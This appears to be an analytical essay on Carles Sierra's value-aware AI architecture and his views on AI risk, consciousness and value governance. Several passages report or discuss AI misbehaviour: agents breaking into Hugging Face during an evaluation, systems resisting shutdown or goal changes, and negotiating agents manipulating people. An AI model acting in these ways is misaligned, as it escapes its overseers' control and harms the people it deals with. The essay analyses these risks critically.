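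The researchers then grouped accounts retweeted by the same people. With all tweets included, the accounts fell into roughly two political camps, plus some unaligned news sources. Using only the moral tweets produced a more realistic map, which separated the far left from the left and the Five Star Movement from the right. Care and harm played little part in the right-wing profile, and loyalty and authority played little part on the left and in the centre.

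Brugnoli and colleagues checked the finer map by comparing its overlap with the coarser one against 10,000 random reshufflings. This test can show that the two maps are related by more than chance, but not that moral content produced the extra detail, since using fewer tweets might also have split the groups. A random sample of the same number of tweets would be a better comparison.

Sierra presents this work as an application of RGNW in which C2 corrects C1's labels where necessary. In the study itself, a classifier labels the tweets and the remaining steps use network analysis, so it provides little evidence about whether a reflective level helps. Prevedello and colleagues call the classifier very accurate but limited to the topics in its training data. Their alternative works on more topics but misses many moral expressions. In February 2025, a browser plug-in that would recommend posts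 from the other side of a debate was still future work.

There is less evidence for the robot. Sierra describes a robot from Ghent University that uses large language models to talk with older people at home, while C2 lets through only replies that respect values such as dignity and privacy. He reports that the system can detect when users move from hobbies and routines to personal memories or health, which he takes as a sign of growing trust, but he doesn't say how many people took part or compare the robot with one without C2. CORDIS's *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, the project's report for the period to March 2025, cites a paper on six interactions with a Furhat, a robot with a projected face. That paper demonstrates a dialogue system that adds live visual information to the language model's prompts. It tests the use of vision in conversation, and six interactions are too few to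 show much about values.

Interviews about robots in elder care also suggest caution about using personal conversation as a measure of success. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), interviewees put privacy ahead of personalised conversation because they feared data breaches and did not trust the robot's abilities. A resident who starts talking about family illness may trust the robot, but the relatives being discussed may not want that information shared with it.

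### A negotiation that exists on paper

Sierra also returns to bargaining, his first subject, and imagines an RGNW agent that negotiates a research contract with a company on behalf of a university. The university values open access and academic independence. Because the company keeps insisting on confidentiality clauses, C1 infers that the company values intellectual property. C2 detects the conflict and looks for a broader value that both sides share, in this case innovation. It then adjusts the C1 modules that generate proposals, and the agent suggests keeping the results confidential for 12 months before publishing them openly.

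The agents of the 1990s scored an offer only by its worth to their own side. The value-aware agent in Sierra's example would maximise a mixture of economic gain and agreement with values, and would accept a small financial loss to respect the other side's values. Sierra reports no trial of such an agent.

The plan depends on guessing motives correctly. If a company demands confidentiality because its data come from patients, for example, publishing after a year would not address its concern. The ability to guess motives could also be used to manipulate people. Sierra suggests that C2 could strengthen the modules that produce appeals to loyalty if the other party responds well to them, but a salesperson could do the same without sharing any of the values involved.

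### Who fills C2, and what it can control

The values that C2 applies have to be defined by people. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) lists who could do this: direct users, the people who deploy a system, those affected by it, the majority of society, vulnerable groups and policymakers. At Hospital del Mar, clinicians have done most of this work. Doctors supplied the list of "patient values", such as freedom from pain, and the planned study asks doctors and nurses, but not patients, what autonomy means. Clinicians know the cases well, but autonomy exists largely to protect patients from clinicians' judgement. Adding a second group of raters made up of patients would be a simple way to improve the study.

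Errors in C0 and C1 are harder to deal with, because C2 evaluates the representation of the world that they supply. If C1 wrongly predicts that the catheter will relieve the patient's pain, C2 will count the catheter as beneficent. Sierra's definition of awareness requires a coherent representation, but a coherent representation can still be false. C2 could detect such a mistake only with independent information, such as a second prediction or a nurse's report, and it would then have to determine which source was correct.

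Large language models pose a further problem for the design. Sierra presents RGNW as an alternative to systems whose behaviour comes from a single trained model, yet the Ghent robot relies on language models for its conversation. C2 can block a model's reply, request another or withhold private data from the model, but none of this changes how the model produces its replies. An electronic institution does not change how its agents decide what to say either, but it only has to check simple messages such as bids. Judging whether a sentence will make an old man feel belittled is much harder, and C2 would probably need another language model to do it. That model's judgments would reflect priorities from its own training that nobody had written into C2.

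Researchers can at least measure such priorities. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) uses clinical cases with two options, each labelled by whether it promotes, violates or does not affect each of the four principles. The principles must conflict in every case, so a model's choices show how it ranks them. The same cases could test the value compass.

A simpler way to steer a language model is to give it written principles. *MedConstBench* (2026) tests how well such "constitutions" work in medical ethics. A panel of judges scores each response from 0 to 2 on twelve criteria, three of which concern justice (fair distribution of resources, attention to vulnerable groups and avoidance of bias). These three begin to define justice, which the Barcelona team could not do, although a response may earn marks for discussing fair distribution without recommending it. To justify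 its added complexity, RGNW should do better on cases like these than the same language model with a page of instructions.

Tzeng and Dignum argue that a system aligned with today's values will drift out of alignment as society's values change, even if it passed every test at the start. They agree with Sierra that multi-agent systems are the right setting for the problem, because people disagree and have to negotiate. But they doubt that fixed rules or utility functions can capture how people live by their values over time. For example, someone who cares about the environment may drive to work in a storm and make up for it by giving up a weekend car trip. A C2 that checked one action at a time would flag the drive, and would need a memory of past compromises to detect that the person was keeping to the value overall.

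Value embedding helps when the situation changes but the values stay the same. If the values change, someone has to revise C2, which should still be easier than redesigning every module. Sierra suggests that C2 could represent a community's values as probability distributions learned from parliamentary debates, court rulings and social media. He lists learning values together with communities as an open problem. Learning from behaviour is also risky because if doctors on a busy ward stop explaining treatments properly, a system that learns from them could conclude that autonomy has become less important.

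## Public positions on AI risk, machine consciousness and who decides

Sierra has also taken public positions on how dangerous AI is, whether machines can be conscious and who should choose their values, some of them while he was president of EurAI, the European Association for Artificial Intelligence. EurAI lists his term as 2020 to 2024 and Holger Hoos, a professor at RWTH Aachen University, as the current president, although the university still called Hoos vice-president in a September 2025 press kit. According to its *About* page, EurAI dates from 1982, promotes AI research and teaching, and has scientific societies as its members. Sierra is also a Fellow of ELLIS, a network of European AI researchers. His documented part in European policy is modest. According to a TU Wien biography, he has evaluated proposals and reviewed projects for the European Union's research programmes.

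In his 2025 keynote, Sierra listed the Barcelona Declaration next to the EU's AI Act as a response to ethical concerns about AI. Luc Steels and Ramón López de Mántaras, the founder of Sierra's institute, organised the 2017 meeting that launched the declaration. The published account, *The Barcelona declaration for the proper development and usage of artificial intelligence*, reports that most participants signed but does not name them, so it does not show whether Sierra signed. The declaration calls for an authority to validate AI systems before widespread use, for explanations that people can challenge, and for clear rules on autonomous systems. It describes the fear that machines will overtake humans as partly science fiction.

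### Extinction warnings

Sierra makes his fullest argument against fears of an AI catastrophe in his chapter in Funcas' *Ingeniería de la IA responsable* (2026), a collection of talks on the future of AI. He objects to a "catastrophist" story, sometimes promoted by prominent people and large companies, in which a superintelligence ends humanity. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Sierra, the story assumes that AI will become conscious and then conclude that the world would work better without people. He adds that it misinforms the public and may serve economic interests.

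Bostrom's argument, however, depends on goals and capability, not consciousness. He argues that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and that most goals give a system reason to acquire resources, avoid shutdown and resist changes to the goal. A system designed to make as many paperclips as possible could harm people because they control the materials and the off switch, even if it felt nothing. To answer this argument, Sierra would have to show that AI systems will not become capable enough to cause such harm, or that people can reliably stop them.

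His description fits the popular version of the story much better. The published account of the Barcelona Declaration describes an experiment in which Facebook researchers trained programs to negotiate, and the programs began producing garbled English. The Sun reported that Facebook had shut the experiment down because two robots had begun speaking their own language, and compared this to *The Terminator*. The researchers had never mentioned stopping it for that reason. Sierra is right that stories like this misinform people.

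In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The incident is closer to what Bostrom had in mind, though on a far smaller scale. The independent evaluator METR investigated the attack. Explaining such a break-in requires assuming that the agents had a goal and the skill to pursue it, but not that they experienced anything.

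Sierra could fairly reply that a break-in falls far short of extinction and calls for the remedies he already recommends. In the keynote, he accepts that nobody can guarantee how an individual, fully autonomous system will behave. He proposes designing the community that surrounds such a system so that unacceptable behaviour leads to repairs and punishment, and incentives encourage good behaviour. On this view, the July attack was a failure of the institution, because the evaluation left the agents able to reach a system outside it.

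This seems to be his best available answer, and it needs no claim about consciousness. But punishment works on the farmers of the Horta because they want water and will still be there for the next rotation. It does not deter an agent that expects to escape detection or already has what it wanted, and a community cannot repair a harm it does not survive. Controls against extinction have to work in advance, as the filter in an electronic institution does. That filter checks only messages that pass through the institution, and in July the agents acted on a system outside the evaluation.

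Sierra also responds to Bostrom more directly, with an argument about capability. In *AI: Interrogating questions*, an editorial from no earlier than November 2019, López de Mántaras, Sierra and Almeda wrote that general human-level AI was "really, really, far away", partly because nobody knew how to give machines common sense. They called the hypotheses behind superintelligence extremely unlikely, though not impossible. In a later essay, *Reflexiones sobre los Sistemas Actuales de Inteligencia Artificial*, Sierra argued that language models fundamentally lack the ability to reason. In his example, Bob is running a marathon and overtakes the runner in tenth place. Bob is now tenth, but Sierra wrote that a language model might get this wrong because it does not build a mental model of the race.

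Later events have weakened these judgements. SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its 'superpowers' and the doomsday narrative* (2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI had announced a solution to one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, although some mathematicians alleged plagiarism. Sierra might say that a machine can produce a proof without understanding it. That could be true, but the danger Bostrom describes comes from what a system can do, and a system that plans well enough to break into a computer network can be dangerous without understanding its actions as a person would.

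López de Mántaras, who spoke at an SMC Spain briefing that month, agrees with Sierra about economic interests. A former Anthropic employee had just warned that AI could cause human extinction before the end of the decade, and several chief executives had called for a halt to development. López de Mántaras saw these statements as "marketing", "distraction" and an attempt to avoid responsibility. He argued that describing models in human terms makes them look more powerful to investors and customers. Senén Barro of the University of Santiago de Compostela saw no basis for saying that an existential risk was imminent, but worried about cybersecurity and the lack of regulation. Nuria Oliver, director of the research centre ELLIS Alicante, warned that the tools can already behave in dangerous ways that nobody foresaw.

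A warning about AI can be true even though the company giving it may well profit from making its product sound frighteningly powerful. Some warnings also come from people with nothing to sell. Sierra's essay cites Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun on the limits of deep learning, and Hinton and Bengio both signed a 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The complaint about responsibility is stronger than the one about marketing. Agencia SINC's *Distracción, 'marketing' y cero responsabilidades* reports that the Spanish experts wanted recent hacks by language models called "cybercrimes" and the developers held legally liable. Liability would give companies a reason to contain their agents better, which should appeal to people on both sides of the argument about extinction.

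### Experience, moral standing and the off switch

Sierra's views on consciousness concern how people should treat AI systems more than how dangerous the systems are. He uses the researcher Ali Ladak's definition, under which something has moral standing if it or its interests matter for their own sake when people judge an action. Sierra grants this standing to anything that can have good or bad experiences, and to anything that has subjective experiences of any kind. This includes humans and animals but not rocks or nations.

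He illustrates this with a thought experiment he credits to the philosopher David Chalmers. A runaway train will kill either one conscious person or a group of "philosophical zombies", beings that function exactly like humans but feel nothing. Most people save the conscious person, although some hesitate when there are very many zombies.

Sierra concludes that present AI systems have no moral standing, so switching one off raises no ethical problem. He writes that they have no experiences or interests of their own and are indifferent to whether they reach a goal or whether they are running.

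The conclusion follows if the premise is true, but Sierra asserts the premise without much argument. He notes that neuroscientists and philosophers have not agreed on what consciousness is and that there are dozens of competing definitions. Given that disagreement, one can still think that present systems probably feel nothing, but it hardly supports certainty. "Indifferent" is also ambiguous. A system might feel nothing about a shutdown and still act to prevent it, because it can only finish its task while it is running. If sound, Sierra's argument shows that people are permitted to switch such a system off, but it doesn't show that they will be able to.

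Sierra concedes that other authors base moral standing on different criteria, such as cognitive capacities like agency and rationality, social relationships, or whether a thing behaves as if it had moral standing. He calls this slippery ground and sets these criteria aside, but his research moves systems closer to meeting them. An agent built on RGNW, the three-level architecture from VALAWAI, would infer what other people believe and want, negotiate with them and explain its conduct in terms of its values. He also takes the conversations with the Ghent robot as a sign of growing trust.

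Someone who thinks relationships confer moral standing might say that a robot has it after keeping an old man company for years. Sierra could answer that the man's attachment is what matters. Removing the robot without warning would be cruel to him, even if the robot itself had no moral standing.

Sierra modelled RGNW on global workspace theory. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) that if this theory is true, a machine with the right structure would be conscious. On their reading, such a machine has specialised modules that work in parallel and compete to get information into a workspace with limited capacity. Both the modules and the current state of the workspace influence which information gets in. The workspace then holds and manipulates this information and broadcasts the result back to the modules. They think language agents,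 which combine a language model with components such as memory and planning, may already meet these conditions or could easily be made to.

RGNW has modules that work in parallel, but Sierra does not describe any competition for limited space, so RGNW as he describes it would probably fail the test. An engineer could still add a bottleneck, perhaps just to stop the reflective level, C2, from receiving more information than it can process.

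Sierra distinguishes consciousness from awareness, by which he means access to a coherent representation that the system can express. But according to global workspace theory, consciousness consists of making information widely available inside a system, so an engineer who aims only for awareness might produce both. Sierra can reject the theory as an account of experience and still use it for engineering ideas. Many philosophers would agree that the theory explains how information becomes available for reasoning and speech, but not why any of it feels like something. He would then need another reason to think that machines cannot be conscious, such as a link between consciousness and living bodies. He promises at the start of the chapter to argue that AI will not become conscious in the sense that applies to living things, but his argument there covers only present systems.

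Even if a future system had experiences, switching it off might not harm it. Sierra grants moral standing to people under the influence of drugs because they can recover. A program can also resume if someone has saved its state, so stopping it is more like anaesthesia than death, though deleting it would be harder to justify.

### Who should choose the values

In the keynote, Sierra asks whether AI developers should put humans in control, and answers "Yes, but as communities". He supports this with a dilemma that also appears in his essay and chapter. A nurse has a healthy patient who keeps coming in with minor complaints, while five patients next door will die within a day unless they get new organs. The dilemma is whether the nurse may kill the healthy patient and use the organs to save the other five.

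According to the keynote, 57.1% of a group of psychopaths said yes, compared with 13.6% of a control group of nurses. According to the chapter, the experiment took place in the prison at Lleida, in Catalonia, and about 65% of the psychopaths accepted the killing. Sierra does not name the original study in either place or explain why the figures differ. The groups may have been small, since three people out of 22 would give 13.6%.

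Sierra takes the answers to show that people differ in how they judge the same situation and how they interpret moral values. He therefore wants a "social contract" with technology, in which a community agrees which rights to give up in exchange for protection of the rest. In the chapter, he writes that Silicon Valley engineers should not decide the ethics of AI alone, and that the people who use a system or are affected by it should take part.

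The experiment gives a reason not to leave the choice to one person, whose judgement may be very unusual, but it does not show that groups choose well. On Sierra's figures, the prisoners would have approved the killing in a vote and the nurses would have rejected it. The healthy patient would be safer with a right that neither group could remove by voting.

Sierra takes his model of good collective decisions from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. He uses her principles to explain the success of the Horta. Water rights come with the land, each farm's share depends on its size, the irrigators elect the officials of their court, and outsiders do not interfere. He also gives the example of a community that shares out timber. The workers make piles of equal size, and a lottery assigns the piles to households. The households do not need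 to agree on a theory of fairness, because nobody can gain by making one pile bigger than the others.

These rules suit people who share a resource and know who belongs to the group. An AI system often affects people outside the group that sets its rules, such as the relatives whose illnesses an old woman discusses with her care robot. The users of a popular chatbot live all over the world and never meet, and the company that trains it decides how much of its behaviour they can change. Sierra would need to explain which community gets to decide for such a system and how that community could make the company comply.

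Unjust communities are a further difficulty because Sierra holds that values are social constructs and that none are universal. The method that took its values from European survey data recommended prohibiting divorce in Albania. An assistant aligned with that norm might refuse to help a woman leave her husband, and someone who denies that any values are universal will struggle to explain why that is wrong. Sierra's keynote lists "Is any set of norms acceptable?" as an open question, though elsewhere he seems to think the answer is no. In their editorial, López de Mántaras and colleagues completely agree that it is morally unacceptable to let a machine decide who lives and who dies, and they make no exception for communities that approve of autonomous weapons.

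One solution would be a list of basic rights that limits what any community may ask of an AI system. Sierra's social contract allows for this, since it should protect the rights that people keep. But someone outside the community would have to enforce the list, and Sierra considers freedom from external interference one of the Horta's strengths. Outside enforcement is compatible with that freedom if outsiders intervene only to protect basic rights, much as a national constitution limits a town council.

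Members of a community may also disagree. Sierra's example is Antigone, who has to choose between burying her brother and obeying the city's ban on burying a traitor. He writes that AI must be able to navigate such tensions, and that its values should therefore be transparent, debatable and adaptable. If Antigone asked a value-aware robot to help her carry the body and it refused, she could learn why if its values were transparent, and debate might change the rule for later families, but her brother would remain unburied. Combining everyone's preferences might not help her either, since the rest of the city could outvote her.

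Sierra's open research problems include value conflicts that nobody can resolve. Designers could at least reduce the harm by letting a system stay out of some disputes. A robot asked to help Antigone bury her brother, for example, might refuse to carry the body and also refuse to report her to the guards.
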